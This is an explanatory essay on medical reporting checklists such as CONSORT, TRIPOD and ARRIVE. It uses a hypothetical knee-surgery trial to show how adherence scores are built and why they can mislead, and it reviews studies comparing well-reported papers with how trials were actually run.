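# Reporting checklists in science: what adherence shows about the quality of a study, and what it would show about research by AI agents

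## What reporting guidelines are and what they were made to do

A reporting guideline is a published list of the minimum information that a paper on a given type of study should contain. It is usually a checklist, and each item names something authors should report, such as how many patients left a trial early and why. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials in medicine, a field with about thirty years of experience with such lists. Many journals require authors to submit a completed checklist with their manuscript, and editors and readers must then decide how much they can infer from it about the study. The same question arises for AI research agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan, run and write up research with little human help, because a list of required elements is an obvious way to decide which of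 their papers to accept.

### The facts a reader needs

Suppose a hospital compares a new painkiller with its usual one in patients recovering from knee surgery. The researchers write that they randomly assigned 100 patients to each drug, and that six weeks later 75% of patients on the new drug could walk unaided, compared with 64% on the old one. A doctor deciding what to prescribe needs several facts that these sentences leave out.

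Randomisation means that chance decides who gets which treatment. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then start out alike, even in respects nobody thought to measure. But Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the manual to the current guideline, that authors sometimes write "random" when they assigned patients by alternation, hospital number or date of birth. If a hospital alternated two drugs, anyone on the ward could work out what the next patient would get.

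Even a properly random list fails if the nurse who enrols patients can read it. She sees that the next patient will get the new drug, the man in front of her looks frail, and she suggests that he come back tomorrow. After a dozen such decisions the new drug has the fitter patients. Allocation concealment means keeping those who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. The Acupuncture Trialists' Collaboration, in *Individual patient data meta-analysis of acupuncture for chronic pain*, set two conditions for it: researchers could not predict a patient's group before registering the patient, and could not change the group afterwards. In several methodological studies that Hopewell and colleagues cite, trials with inadequate or unclear concealment gave larger treatment effects than trials whose authors reported adequate concealment. (That comparison puts badly run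 trials and badly described ones in the same group, so it cannot by itself tell them apart.)

Blinding comes later in the trial and means withholding the assignment from patients, carers, or those who measure the outcome, if knowing it might influence them. A physiotherapist who knows which drug a patient took may be generous in judging whether the patient can walk unaided, but knowing the drug would hardly change whether she records a death. Blinding therefore matters more for outcomes that require more judgment. It is also sometimes impossible, whereas researchers can always conceal the allocation.

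Leaving out patients who drop out can also distort the result. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients on the new drug stopped taking it because of nausea, and the authors left them out of the analysis. Of the remaining 80, 60 could walk unaided, which gives the 75% in the paper. Of the 20 who stopped, only 4 could. With them included, 64 of the 100 patients could walk unaided, the same as on the old drug. An intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the group to which they were assigned, whatever treatment they received, would have shown no difference between the drugs.

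Doctors need these facts, and so do people who write systematic reviews, which gather the existing research on a question by a stated search method, appraise each study and often pool the results. In *Building resilience for future adversity*, a review of programmes meant to help adults cope with stress, the reviewers could find no information for more than half of the randomised trials on five of the seven points they wanted to appraise.

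### How CONSORT arose

Early guidance for authors did little about this. *Helping editors, peer reviewers and authors improve the clarity, completeness and transparency* says that the guides an international committee of medical editors issued in the late 1970s dealt only with formatting. The same article says that Hotopf and colleagues looked at the reports of 122 randomised trials of treatments for depression and found that only one gave any detail of how the researchers had randomised.

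Two initiatives, SORT and Asilomar, proposed standards for reporting trials in 1994, and their proposals led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. Its developers still quote the reason given by Douglas Altman, a statistician and early advocate: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". They have revised the CONSORT checklist three times. The 2001 version had 22 items (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*), the 2010 version had 25, and the 2025 version has 30.

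Other fields of health research copied CONSORT's format. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) covers systematic reviews. STROBE, published in 2007, covers observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment. ARRIVE covers experiments on animals. The EQUATOR Network, set up in 2006 to promote such guidelines, keeps a library of them. The library held 191 guidelines in October 2011, according to *Does journal endorsement of reporting guidelines influence the completeness of reporting* (Shamseer, Stevens and colleagues, 2012), and 468 about a decade later, according to *Ten simple rules for good research practice*.

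### CONSORT 2025

To develop the current version of the list, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025, *CONSORT 2025 statement*) first searched the literature for criticisms of the 2010 version and for evidence on what biases trials. They then put the resulting proposals to a Delphi survey, which is repeated in rounds to find where a group agrees. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each item belonged in the list, with 317 taking part in the first round, 303 in the second and 290 in the third. They included 198 statisticians and other methodologists, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives. Thirty invited experts discussed the results online over two days in March 2023. When they disagreed, they held anonymous advisory polls with no fixed threshold for consensus. A smaller executive group settled the wording in Oxford the following month. The list therefore reflects what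 a large and mostly methodological group thinks readers need, based partly on evidence about bias.

The group added seven items. Authors should now state:

- where others can get the trial's data and code
- their own conflicts of interest
- how patients or the public took part in the research
- which sites and which staff were eligible to deliver the treatment
- how they assessed harms
- whom they included in each analysis, and how they handled missing data
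- how staff actually delivered the treatment, and what other care patients received

The group also rewrote three items. One now covers access to the statistical analysis plan as well as the protocol, which is written before a study starts and describes how it will be done and analysed. Another covers changes made after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes. The third covers the numbers behind each result. The group merged the item on how far the findings generalise into the item on limitations.

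A new section on open science brings together registration, the protocol and analysis plan, data sharing, and funding and conflicts of interest. Most of the checklist concerns the paper's text, but several items in this section direct readers to artefacts (records of the work other than the paper itself) that they could use to check the text.

The checklist comes with a flow diagram. The template from CONSORT (2026) has boxes for the number of people assessed for eligibility, excluded, randomised, given the treatment, lost to follow-up and analysed, with room for reasons. In the knee trial, the 20 patients with nausea would have to appear in one of those boxes.

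### What counts as an answer

The items are short, and a careless author can satisfy the wording of most of them with a phrase. The manual sets out what a useful answer contains. For example, item 17a reads "Who generated the random allocation sequence and the method used". "Patients were randomised" gives neither the person nor the method. A useful answer would be "A statistician with no other role in the trial generated the sequence by computer", which shows readers that the sequence was unpredictable and that the person who generated it was not involved in enrolment.

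Item 18 covers allocation concealment, the "Mechanism used to implement the random allocation sequence". Reporting only "sealed envelopes" is too vague, because a nurse can hold a thin envelope up to the light, or open several and choose. Hopewell and colleagues therefore look for envelopes that are sequentially numbered, opaque and sealed, and that staff open in order, only after writing the patient's name on them. In one of their model answers, the team lined the envelopes with foil, put carbon paper inside to transfer the patient's name to the card, and filmed the sealed envelopes so that a second researcher could check them later. In *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment*, a study of physical therapy trials, two assessors put trials that reported "sealed envelopes" without further detail in the same group as trials with no concealment at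 all.

Authors often answer item 21b, "Definition of who is included in each analysis", with the label "modified intention-to-treat", which may mean that they excluded patients who never took a dose, patients with no final measurement, or something else. A sufficient answer names the patients left out and gives the group in which the authors counted the rest. "Double blind" is also ambiguous. In a survey covering 200 trials described that way, trial authors reported 18 different combinations of people who had actually been blinded.

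### Reported, sound and true

People often confuse three separate questions: whether researchers reported how they assigned patients, whether they assigned them soundly, and whether the new drug works. The knee trial's paper might state openly that a nurse alternated the two drugs as patients arrived. It would then score well for adherence, the extent to which a paper contains the information that the items ask for, but the method would still be bad. Conversely, researchers who looked up the protocols of some trials found plans for proper concealment that the published papers had never mentioned.

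A sound method does not guarantee a true result either. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty flawless trials of a useless drug will seem to show an effect. A badly run trial of a drug that works may well reach the correct conclusion.

Methodological quality is how well a study was designed, carried out and analysed, regardless of how it was reported. People outside the research team can't observe this directly, so reviewers assess the risk of bias, meaning how likely it is that flaws in the study pushed its result away from the truth. Because they base this judgement mostly on the paper, what it reports limits what they can conclude. Under the first version of the risk-of-bias tool from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, they rated allocation concealment as adequate, inadequate or, if the paper didn't describe it, unclear.

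It is easy to mistake a report of a method for evidence that the method was sound. The Composite Quality Score, a short test for appraising clinical trials, includes a criterion that requires only that the paper report allocation concealment in some form. *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* acknowledges that such a criterion rejects trials that don't mention concealment but passes trials that describe an inadequate method. The knee trial with its alternating nurse could pass. The systematic review *Effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions for smokers with Crohn's disease* uses a reporting guideline as its whole quality assessment. Its section headed "Quality evaluation" consists of two reviewers applying CONSORT.

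### What the developers intended

The developers of reporting guidelines reject their use as measures of study quality. Hopewell and colleagues write in the CONSORT statement that it "is not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument", and it contains no recommendations for designing or running a trial. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) argue against this use at length in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*. They work at the UK EQUATOR Centre in Oxford, and one of them, Gary Collins, is also an author of CONSORT 2025.

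Logullo and colleagues start from the purpose of reporting checklists, which is to help authors write. Researchers who study the literature nevertheless use adherence as a proxy for the quality of reporting and sometimes, "inadequately" in their view, for the quality of the study. A checklist does not become a measuring instrument because experts agree that its items matter. The developer of a quality-of-life questionnaire has to show that it measures what it should and that different users get the same answer from it. Logullo and colleagues know of no reporting checklist that went through those tests. There is also no agreed pass mark. One team may call a paper well reported at 70% adherence and another may require 80%, although a list of minimum information implies 100%, which almost no published paper reaches.

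They praise one exception, a separate scoring form for TRIPOD, the guideline for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. TRIPOD's developers published the form, which breaks each item into narrower questions with instructions. (Collins helped develop TRIPOD, as disclosed in the article.) Even this form measures only the quality of reporting. By contrast, the developers of STREGA, a guideline for genetic studies, warned readers not to screen manuscripts with their list to determine a study's quality or validity.

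This argument concerns what the checklists were built and tested for. Only data can show whether papers with high adherence happen to come from better studies. The developers have also caused some of the confusion, because they chose many items that deal with sources of bias in a trial and they encourage readers and editors to use CONSORT when appraising papers. *Guidelines for Reporting Medical Research*, a review of several guidelines, even describes CONSORT's main aim as preventing the publication of inadequately designed trials. Hopewell and colleagues make the weaker claim that full reporting can expose a deficiency and that a researcher who knows the list may plan a better trial.

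### From the study to the reader

A doctor who draws a conclusion from a study is several steps removed from what happened on the ward. Researchers run the study, and authors, who may not have been present when patients enrolled, describe it in a manuscript. The authors then fill in the submitted checklist, a form on which they state where, or whether, the manuscript covers each item. On CONSORT's blank form, the column to complete is headed "Reported on page no.", so a finished form is a list of page numbers.

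The journal's check comes next, and it varies widely. A journal endorses a guideline by stating its support for it, usually in the instructions to authors. Shamseer and colleagues count such a statement as the minimum, and some journals also require a completed checklist with each submission. Papers in endorsing journals tend to be more complete, though Hopewell and colleagues concede that nobody can prove endorsement is the cause. An editor at an endorsing journal may compare the checklist with the manuscript line by line, or may file the checklist unread. Finally, a reader judges the study from the published paper.

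Only the people at the start of this chain saw the study take place. In the knee trial, for example, the random list might have hung on the office wall, while the author, writing up a year later, believed the ward had used sealed, opaque, numbered envelopes as planned. He would describe the envelopes on page 6 and enter "6" beside item 18. An editor would find a complete description there, and a doctor reading the paper would rate the concealment as adequate.

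## How adherence is turned into a score, and what the score hides

A published adherence figure, such as a median of 44% for a set of papers, depends on several decisions by the raters who compare each paper with the checklist. Two teams that decide differently can get very different percentages from similar papers. TRIPOD, the guideline for prediction models, has an unusually well-documented scoring procedure, set out in a form that Logullo and colleagues praise.

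### From a paper to a percentage

Heus, Damen and colleagues (2019), in *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines*, explain how the form works. Raters first split each item into its elements. Item 5a asks for the study setting, including the number and location of centres, and the form turns this into three statements, one each for setting, number and location. For each statement the rater answers yes, no or not applicable. A fourth answer, "referenced", is for authors who point to another publication for the information, which the form accepts for some elements. An item usually counts as met only if the rater answered yes or not applicable for every element. The rater then divides:

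adherence = items met ÷ items applicable

Suppose a paper describes the development of a new model, and the form has 30 items for papers of that kind. Two items don't apply and the paper meets 14 of the other 28, so its adherence is 14 ÷ 28, or 50%. Raters can also calculate adherence to a single item across many papers by dividing the number of papers that meet it by the number to which it applies.

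The 44% comes from *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (2018), in which Heus, Damen and colleagues scored 146 papers published before TRIPOD came out. Individual papers ranged from 16% to 81%. The team refined their scoring form through discussion and pilot scoring. When three members scored six studies in duplicate, 16 items caused disagreement or doubt more than once. They did not formally test whether different users get the same answers.

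### What counts as reported

Suppose the paper on the knee trial gives the main outcome as walking unaided at six weeks, but leaves out who judged this and how. Under the 2010 version of CONSORT, authors should define their outcomes completely, including how and when they assessed them. A rater using a three-grade scale would call the item partly reported. If the only choices were yes and no, a strict rater would answer no and a lenient one yes.

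The credit given for partial reporting has a large effect on the score for a whole checklist. If a paper fully reports 12 of 30 items, partly reports 10 and omits 8, it scores 40% when partly reported items earn nothing, 57% when they earn half a point and 73% when they earn a full point.

Published results for ARRIVE, the guideline for animal experiments, differ even more. Under item 12, authors should define their primary and secondary outcomes. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Quality of interventional animal experiments in Chinese journals*, counted the item as met if a paper reported any part of it, and 94% of 4,342 papers passed. Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018), in *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, found the item fully reported in 98% to 100% of papers on animal welfare, analgesia and anaesthesia. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*,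 where Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) broke ARRIVE into 108 questions, the figure was 2% to 3%. The three teams read different papers, so reporting may have differed somewhat between them, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Item 6b, on steps to reduce bias, allows a cleaner comparison because different scoring rules can be applied to the same papers. The item covers both randomisation and blinding. Among the comparison papers in Hair and colleagues' trial, 29% reported on randomisation and 19% on blinded assessment, but only 8% satisfied the item. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, which accepts either part, more than a quarter of the same papers would have passed.

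TRIPOD's item on the title has four elements, and Heus and colleagues found all four for only 8 of 170 models (5%). *Methodological quality of radiomic-based prognostic studies in gastric cancer* scored 22 papers that use medical images to predict the course of stomach cancer, and it passed every title. Titles may have improved since 2014, but the second study's raters probably also read the item more loosely.

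### Items that do not apply

The score in the stomach cancer study also depended heavily on which items were counted. The papers met an average of 20.45 of TRIPOD's 35 items, or 58%. The raters reported 73% because they excluded seven items, six of them about validating an existing model. Excluding the validation items is fair to authors who did no validation, but a reader who sees only "73%" may assume that the papers covered nearly three quarters of the full list.

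Whether an item applies is often a matter of opinion. Heus and colleagues call the decision subjective, and they had the most trouble with items that contain phrases such as "if relevant". The decision is even harder when a paper leaves out information. If authors never mention excluding any animals, a rater can't tell whether they excluded none or failed to report the ones they did exclude. If the rater assumes none, the item on reasons for exclusion drops out of the calculation and the paper's percentage goes up, even though the authors may have excluded animals without saying so.

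Leung and colleagues scored one item in a way that no paper could fail. They marked the number of independent replications as "reported" if a paper gave it and as "not applicable" if it didn't. They removed the item before the analysis because it applied to only 10 of their 236 papers.

### Two papers with the same total

Even if raters agreed on all of this, the total would still mislead, because the formula gives every item the same weight. Suppose two hospitals each test the new knee drug, and each paper reports 29 of the 30 items in CONSORT 2025. One paper omits who funded the trial and the other omits allocation concealment, but both score 97%.

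A reader of the first paper doesn't know whether the drug's manufacturer paid for the research. The reader has reason to be more suspicious, but can still check how the researchers assigned, treated and counted the patients. With the second paper, the reader can't rule out that the enrolling nurse steered fitter patients towards the new drug. The second trial may well have used proper envelopes, but a doctor can't tell that from its 97% score.

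Giving concealment more weight would separate the two papers' scores, but someone would have to justify the weight chosen. If concealment counted for five points and every other item for one, the first paper would score 33 out of 34 (97%) and the second 29 out of 34 (85%). The right weight may also change from one question to the next, as it would for blinding, which matters more for some outcomes than for others.

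### When reviewers relied on summed scores

Much of the evidence about total scores comes from scales that reviewers built to measure the quality of trials. Like adherence scores, these scales add up unlike items, and many of the items concern reporting, although the scales are not reporting guidelines.

Jüni and colleagues (1999) tested what happens when reviewers use such totals to decide which trials to trust. They used 25 scales to sort 17 trials into high and low quality. The trials compared low-molecular-weight heparin with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. For each scale, they pooled the results of the high-quality and low-quality trials separately.

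With six of the scales, trials rated high-quality showed no significant advantage for low-molecular-weight heparin, while those rated low-quality did. With seven others, only the high-quality trials showed a significant advantage. With the remaining 12, the two groups gave similar results. Depending on the scale, the estimated risk of a clot in the high-quality trials was between 37% and 10% lower with low-molecular-weight heparin than with standard heparin, and the 10% estimate was compatible with no difference. A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have found a significant advantage for the drug or none, depending on the scale.

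Seventeen trials are few, so chance may have produced some of these reversals. Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), who developed one of the scales, objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* that Jüni and colleagues had tested its 1990 version, which had since changed. An improved scale might have done better, but reviewers at the time could choose any of the 25, and they could not tell from the total score whether another scale would reverse their conclusion.

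Jüni and colleagues also looked at single features of the trials. Trials in which the people assessing the outcome knew which drug a patient had received exaggerated the benefit of low-molecular-weight heparin by 35% on average (plausible range 1% to 57%). They found no significant link between the results and allocation concealment. There were too few trials to show that concealment is unimportant, but weights chosen in advance to favour it would have missed the feature that seemed to matter here. *Failure of a numerical quality assessment scale to identify potential risk*, a later comparison of a scale with separate judgements of bias, recommends assessing each feature individually, partly because the important ones differ between fields.

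*Risk of bias versus quality assessment of randomised controlled trials* (Hartling, Ospina and colleagues, 2009) compared a summed score with a judgement of risk of bias in 163 trials in children. The score came from the Jadad scale, which covers randomisation, blinding and withdrawals and took a rater about a minute and a half per trial. The judgement came from Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, which took nearly nine minutes per trial. The correlation between the overall results was too low to distinguish from chance (P = 0.395).

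The Jadad scale and the Cochrane tool agreed well on randomisation and blinding, where their criteria are similar, but poorly on patients who dropped out. The Jadad scale emphasises whether a paper reports withdrawals, whereas reviewers using the Cochrane tool judge how the researchers dealt with the missing data. The knee trial could meet the Jadad criterion by openly stating that it left out the 20 patients with nausea, but a reviewer using the Cochrane tool should mark it down for leaving them out.

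A low correlation does not by itself show which method is better. One result favours the Cochrane tool. Trials it rated as having a high or unclear risk of bias had an average effect of 0.52 in standardised units, compared with 0.23 for those it rated low risk, as expected if the tool picks out exaggerated results. But only six of the 163 trials were rated low risk, so the comparison is weak. Another 96 were rated "unclear", partly because their reports gave too little information.

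Raters using the Cochrane tool often disagreed. Hartling and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.74 for how the researchers generated the random sequence and 0.13 for whether they had reported outcomes selectively. Agreement was generally poorer on questions that needed more judgement. All the raters worked at the same institution, so raters from different groups would probably agree less.

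Reporting checklists have the same difficulty. In the ARRIVE trial, agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but slightly below zero on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Keeping only the items that raters agree on makes the score more consistent, but may remove the items that matter most in deciding whether to believe the result.

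### All or nothing

If an editor avoids weighing items by requiring all of them, the share of papers that pass depends heavily on the length of the list. Suppose a list has 108 questions, as in the ARRIVE trial, and papers meet each one independently with probability 0.95. The chance that a paper meets them all is 0.95^108, or about 0.4%. At 0.99 per question, it is about 34%. For half of all papers to pass, the probability per question would have to be about 0.994.

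Merging or splitting checklist items changes the pass rate even if the reporting stays the same. If a paper must report all 30 items to pass, and has an independent 95% chance of reporting each one, it has about a 21% chance of passing. The same problem occurs within a single item that has several elements. TRIPOD's item on the abstract has 12, and only 3 of the 170 models in Heus and colleagues' 2018 survey had them all.

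More papers would pass than this arithmetic implies, because a careless author tends to leave out many items together, so omissions are not independent. Even so, no paper in the ARRIVE trial was fully compliant. In *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor*, a survey of ten years of publications, no paper met the whole of TRIPOD, although scores ran from 25% to 89%. A pass-or-fail rule would have failed the best and worst of these papers alike. It would also fail both knee papers, one for its funding statement and the other for its concealment, so it still gives every item equal weight.

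### How researchers report their own scoring

A reader could allow for many of these problems if researchers published their scoring rules, but they rarely do. Dal Santo, Rice and colleagues, in *Methods and results of studies on reporting guideline adherence are poorly reported*, examined 148 recent studies that scored papers against CONSORT, PRISMA, STROBE or STARD (the guideline for studies of diagnostic tests). Only 14 explained their coding well enough for someone else to repeat it. Another five explained it in part, and 129 gave too little information to show how the raters had decided. Nineteen didn't state whether they had scored items as yes or no or with several grades.

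Forty-nine of the studies gave the rating of every item in every paper, which would let a reader recalculate the total under another rule. Only four gave both these ratings and a repeatable explanation. (Two members of Dal Santo's team disclosed that they were authors of three of those four.)

In their abstracts, 90 of the studies classed reporting as adequate or inadequate. Six found it adequate, but none of these explained their coding or gave item-level results. The raters may have used sensible rules, but nobody can check whether the papers were well reported or the raters were lenient.

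### Reading a published percentage

Published scores for TRIPOD include medians of 44% in the 2018 survey by Heus and colleagues, 46% in obstetrics and 57% in *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models*, and a mean of 73% in the stomach cancer papers. These scores shouldn't be used to rank the fields, because teams can score the same item differently. The stomach cancer team passed every title on an item that 95% of models had failed in the 2018 survey, and a few such differences could account for much of the spread. Fixed thresholds have the same problem, since a paper that scores 70% with one team might get 50% from another.

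Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy, provided that the same raters apply the same rules to both groups and don't know which group a paper belongs to, because any excess strictness then affects both groups. Results for individual items are even more useful, because a reader can look up the result for allocation concealment regardless of how the team scored the title. But a lenient rule can hide a real difference even in the results for a single item. When Leung and colleagues compared journals that did and did not support ARRIVE, before and after its publication, nearly every paper in all four groups passed on item 12, which left almost no room for an improvement to show.

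## Whether well-reported trials are better-run trials

A score that counts the funding statement and allocation concealment equally could still be a rough guide to how well a trial was run, because researchers who carefully describe all their methods may also have been careful in running the trial. Researchers have tested in two ways whether adherence predicts better-run trials.

Researchers use two methods to test whether well-reported trials are better run. In the first, they score a set of papers for adherence to a reporting checklist, judge from the same papers how well the trials were run, and look for a correlation. In the second, they compare each paper with the trial's protocol or ask the people who ran the trial. The first method takes far less work, but part of any correlation it produces comes from basing both ratings on the same paper.

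### Two ratings of one paper

Suppose the paper on the knee trial says "Patients were randomised" and nothing about concealment. A rater scoring adherence marks the item as missing. A second rater, judging methodological quality from the same sentence, can answer only "unclear". If the paper had described the envelopes used to conceal allocation, both ratings would have been higher, even though the trial would have been run the same way. Across a hundred such papers, the two ratings would correlate even if every hospital had used the same envelopes and the authors had decided at random whether to mention them.

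Reviewers often find that trial reports lack the descriptions they need. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* (Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues, 2020) collected the judgements that Cochrane reviewers had made about 989 trials, in 64 reviews from late 2016. Of 6,471 judgements, 39% were "unclear", and for allocation concealment the figure was 61%. Trials published since 2010 had a somewhat smaller share of "unclear" ratings than those from 1995 or earlier. Rademaker and colleagues use this share to measure how well trials are reported, which is reasonable. But when researchers use the same ratings to measure how well trials were run, and then compare them with adherence, part of any correlation they find arises because both measures depend on reporting.

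Some researchers count a missing description as a fault. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment* classed allocation concealment as inappropriate in 348 of 393 physical therapy trials. In 282 of these, the paper left the method unclear or didn't report it. The other 66 described a method that the assessors considered unsafe.

Reviewers in 2026 still find the same gaps in trial reports. *Adjunctive Use of Platelet‐Rich Plasma With Fractional CO2 Laser*, a review of treatments for acne scars, rated all seven trials as raising "some concerns" about randomisation because the papers gave too little detail. (Cochrane's current tool has no "unclear" rating, so trials with missing information often get "some concerns" instead.) *Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise* found that half of its studies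 did not describe concealment, and adds that this does not show the concealment was inadequate. *The quality of reporting* (2012) describes systematic reviews that judged the same trials differently, and suggests that one possible reason is the way the trial reports were written.

### Sixty placebo-controlled trials

The best-known study of this kind is *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (Huwiler-Müntener, Jüni and colleagues, 2002). It scored the reports of 60 placebo-controlled trials, published in English-language journals between 1985 and 1997, on a 25-item scale based on the first CONSORT list, then divided them into low, intermediate and high scorers. It used adequate allocation concealment, appropriate blinding and an intention-to-treat analysis as indicators of methodological quality.

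| | Low-scoring papers (23 trials, median score 9) | High-scoring papers (18 trials, median score 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate allocation concealment | at most 1 | 8 (44%) |
| Adequate blinding | 16 (70%) | 16 (89%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 9 (39%) | 13 (72%) |

The concealment figures are almost worthless as evidence about conduct, because concealment was unclear in 22 of the 23 low-scoring papers. Blinding is more informative. Most of the badly reported trials were properly blinded, and the difference between the groups is small enough to be chance with so few trials. (All the trials used a placebo, so blinding was probably better than in trials generally.)

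The figures for intention-to-treat analysis are weaker support than they seem for the idea that good reports come from good trials. Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues also grouped trials by the type of analysis used and compared their reporting scores. The median score was 15.0 for the 33 trials known to have used an intention-to-treat analysis and 14.5 for the 14 known to have used an on-treatment analysis, which counts patients according to the treatment they actually took. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.67).

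Low scorers can use intention-to-treat analysis much less often than high scorers, even though users and non-users score the same, because the two comparisons cover different trials. The comparison of medians covers 47 trials (33 plus 14) and leaves out 13 whose analysis was evidently unclear. The percentages for low and high scorers include those 13 and count them as trials without an intention-to-treat analysis.

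The published figures show roughly how the 13 were split between high and low scorers. Every low-scoring trial scored 10.5 or less, and 14 of them were not known to have used an intention-to-treat analysis. At most seven of those 14 were on-treatment trials, because with eight or more the median score for on-treatment trials could not have been 14.5. At least seven low-scoring trials therefore had an unclear analysis. Excluding those seven, nine of the remaining 16 low-scoring trials (56%) used intention-to-treat. If ten were unclear, the figure becomes nine of 13 (69%), close to the 72% among high scorers.

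Much of the gap between 39% and 72% therefore reflects papers that did not make their analysis clear. Among papers that did, trials with a sound analysis were hardly any better reported than trials with an unsound one. Authors can describe an unsound analysis as fully as a sound one. With only 14 on-treatment trials, though, the study could have missed a modest difference.

### Later correlations

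Newer studies have found the association again, and it is small. *Completeness of Reporting Is Suboptimal in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) covers a random sample of 200 rehabilitation trials published in 68 journals between 2011 and 2020. Mean adherence to CONSORT was 65%. One reviewer scored adherence, and two others judged risk of bias with Cochrane's current tool. Adherence was 5.5 percentage points lower in trials at high risk of bias than in trials at low risk, with a plausible range from no difference to 10.9 points. On a 25-item checklist, 5.5 points is one or two items.

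Other features were associated with larger differences in adherence. It was 10.2 points higher in trials with a registered protocol, and 11.7 points higher in the top quarter of journals by impact than in the bottom quarter. Some of the 5.5-point gap probably comes from overlap between the ratings, because reviewers can hardly judge a trial to be at low risk of bias unless the paper describes how the researchers assigned patients.

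*African HIV/AIDS Trials Are More Likely to Report Adequate Allocation Concealment* examined 190 trials. Researchers reported adequate concealment more often when they also included a CONSORT flow diagram or stated that they had calculated the sample size in advance. The odds of reporting it were also about three times as high for African trials as for North American ones. These results show only that some researchers report all parts of a trial thoroughly. The African teams may have concealed the allocation more often or only described it more often.

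*Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer* used outcomes that had less to do with the checklist. It examined whether trials that described the radiotherapy adequately were also less likely to report their results in a biased way. It found this link for side effects but not for the main measure of whether the treatment worked. The study was small, so it cannot rule out a link with the main results, but it gives little support for treating a good description as a sign of trustworthy results.

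### Comparing papers with protocols and records

Researchers can avoid this circularity if they can find out how a trial was run without relying on the paper. Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004) did this in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*. They studied the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded North American network of more than 260 institutions that runs cancer trials. They included all the phase III trials (large trials comparing treatments) that the group had completed since it was founded in 1968, except three that were never published. This left 56 trials and 58 papers. They extracted the methods from the papers and the protocols, and the group's statistical office then verified what had been done.

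The table gives the results for the 58 papers. The last column is the difference between the other two, which assumes that no paper reported something the group had not done.

| Feature | Papers that reported it | Done, according to the group | Silent papers whose trial had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 24 | 58 | 34 of 34 |
| Sample size calculated in advance | 9 | 44 | 35 of 49 |
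| Accepted risk of a false positive set in advance | 6 | 44 | 38 of 52 |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 40 | 48 | 8 of 18 |
| Account of patients who dropped out | 53 | 53 | 0 of 5 |

All 34 trials whose reports did not mention allocation concealment had in fact used it. Of the trials whose reports did not mention intention-to-treat analysis, slightly more than half had not used it. An omission therefore has no fixed meaning, even within one organisation. The group concealed allocation in every trial because it assigned patients through a central office, which its authors perhaps found too routine to mention. Its choice of analysis varied from trial to trial.

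The protocols showed that concealment had been adequate in every trial, and they raised the number of known sample size calculations from nine to 40. For the last four, the evidence came only from the group's statistical office. Two of that office's staff co-wrote the study, so the group was partly vouching for itself.

Soares and colleagues acknowledge that this was a select sample. Before a trial could begin, its protocol was reviewed by the group's members, statistics and data management specialists at headquarters, and the National Cancer Institute, which funded the work. Few trials get that much scrutiny. All the trials also used central randomisation, so the perfect result for concealment reflects one good system more than the separate work of 56 research teams.

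In a commentary printed beside the paper, Auro del Giglio and Luciano Jose Costa called the findings reassuring for readers. They worried that systematic reviewers who had not checked protocols might have thrown out good trials. Three letters published later that month, under the title *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, disputed this optimism. Handoll (2004) pointed out that an established and motivated group was likely to run its trials well, and that trial methods are not good in every discipline. Vlassov (2004), replying to the commentary, wrote that many authors leave out details because those details are unattractive. He thought patients would be safer if readers relied only on what is clearly reported. Brewer (2004) called it dangerous to assume that researchers followed their protocol exactly, especially if the report doesn't reflect it.

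Brewer's objection applies to every study that compares papers with protocols, because a protocol records only what was planned. A nurse may open envelopes that the protocol said should stay sealed. Soares and colleagues partly met this objection by asking the statistical office what had been done, but a central office would not necessarily know what happened at each of hundreds of hospitals. Vlassov's objection is harder to test. If authors hide embarrassing methods, bad trials should be unusually common among the papers that leave methods out, but a network with few bad trials offers little chance to detect this.

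### Beyond one cancer group

Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials*, extended the comparison to 429 phase III trials from eight cancer networks sponsored by the National Cancer Institute. They again found that the methods were poorly reported but, according to the protocols, mostly good. Soares and Djulbegovic worked on both studies.

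According to a conference abstract on the project, *Impact of reported vs. actual methodological quality assessment on treatment effect size*, the team based "actual quality" on information from either the protocol or the paper. Under that rule, a trial's actual quality can rarely be rated lower than its reported quality, and a method planned in the protocol but abandoned in practice would still count. The study is therefore good evidence that authors leave sound plans out of their papers, but much weaker evidence that the trials were sound. It also covers the same kind of supervised network, so it provides no evidence on Handoll's point about other disciplines.

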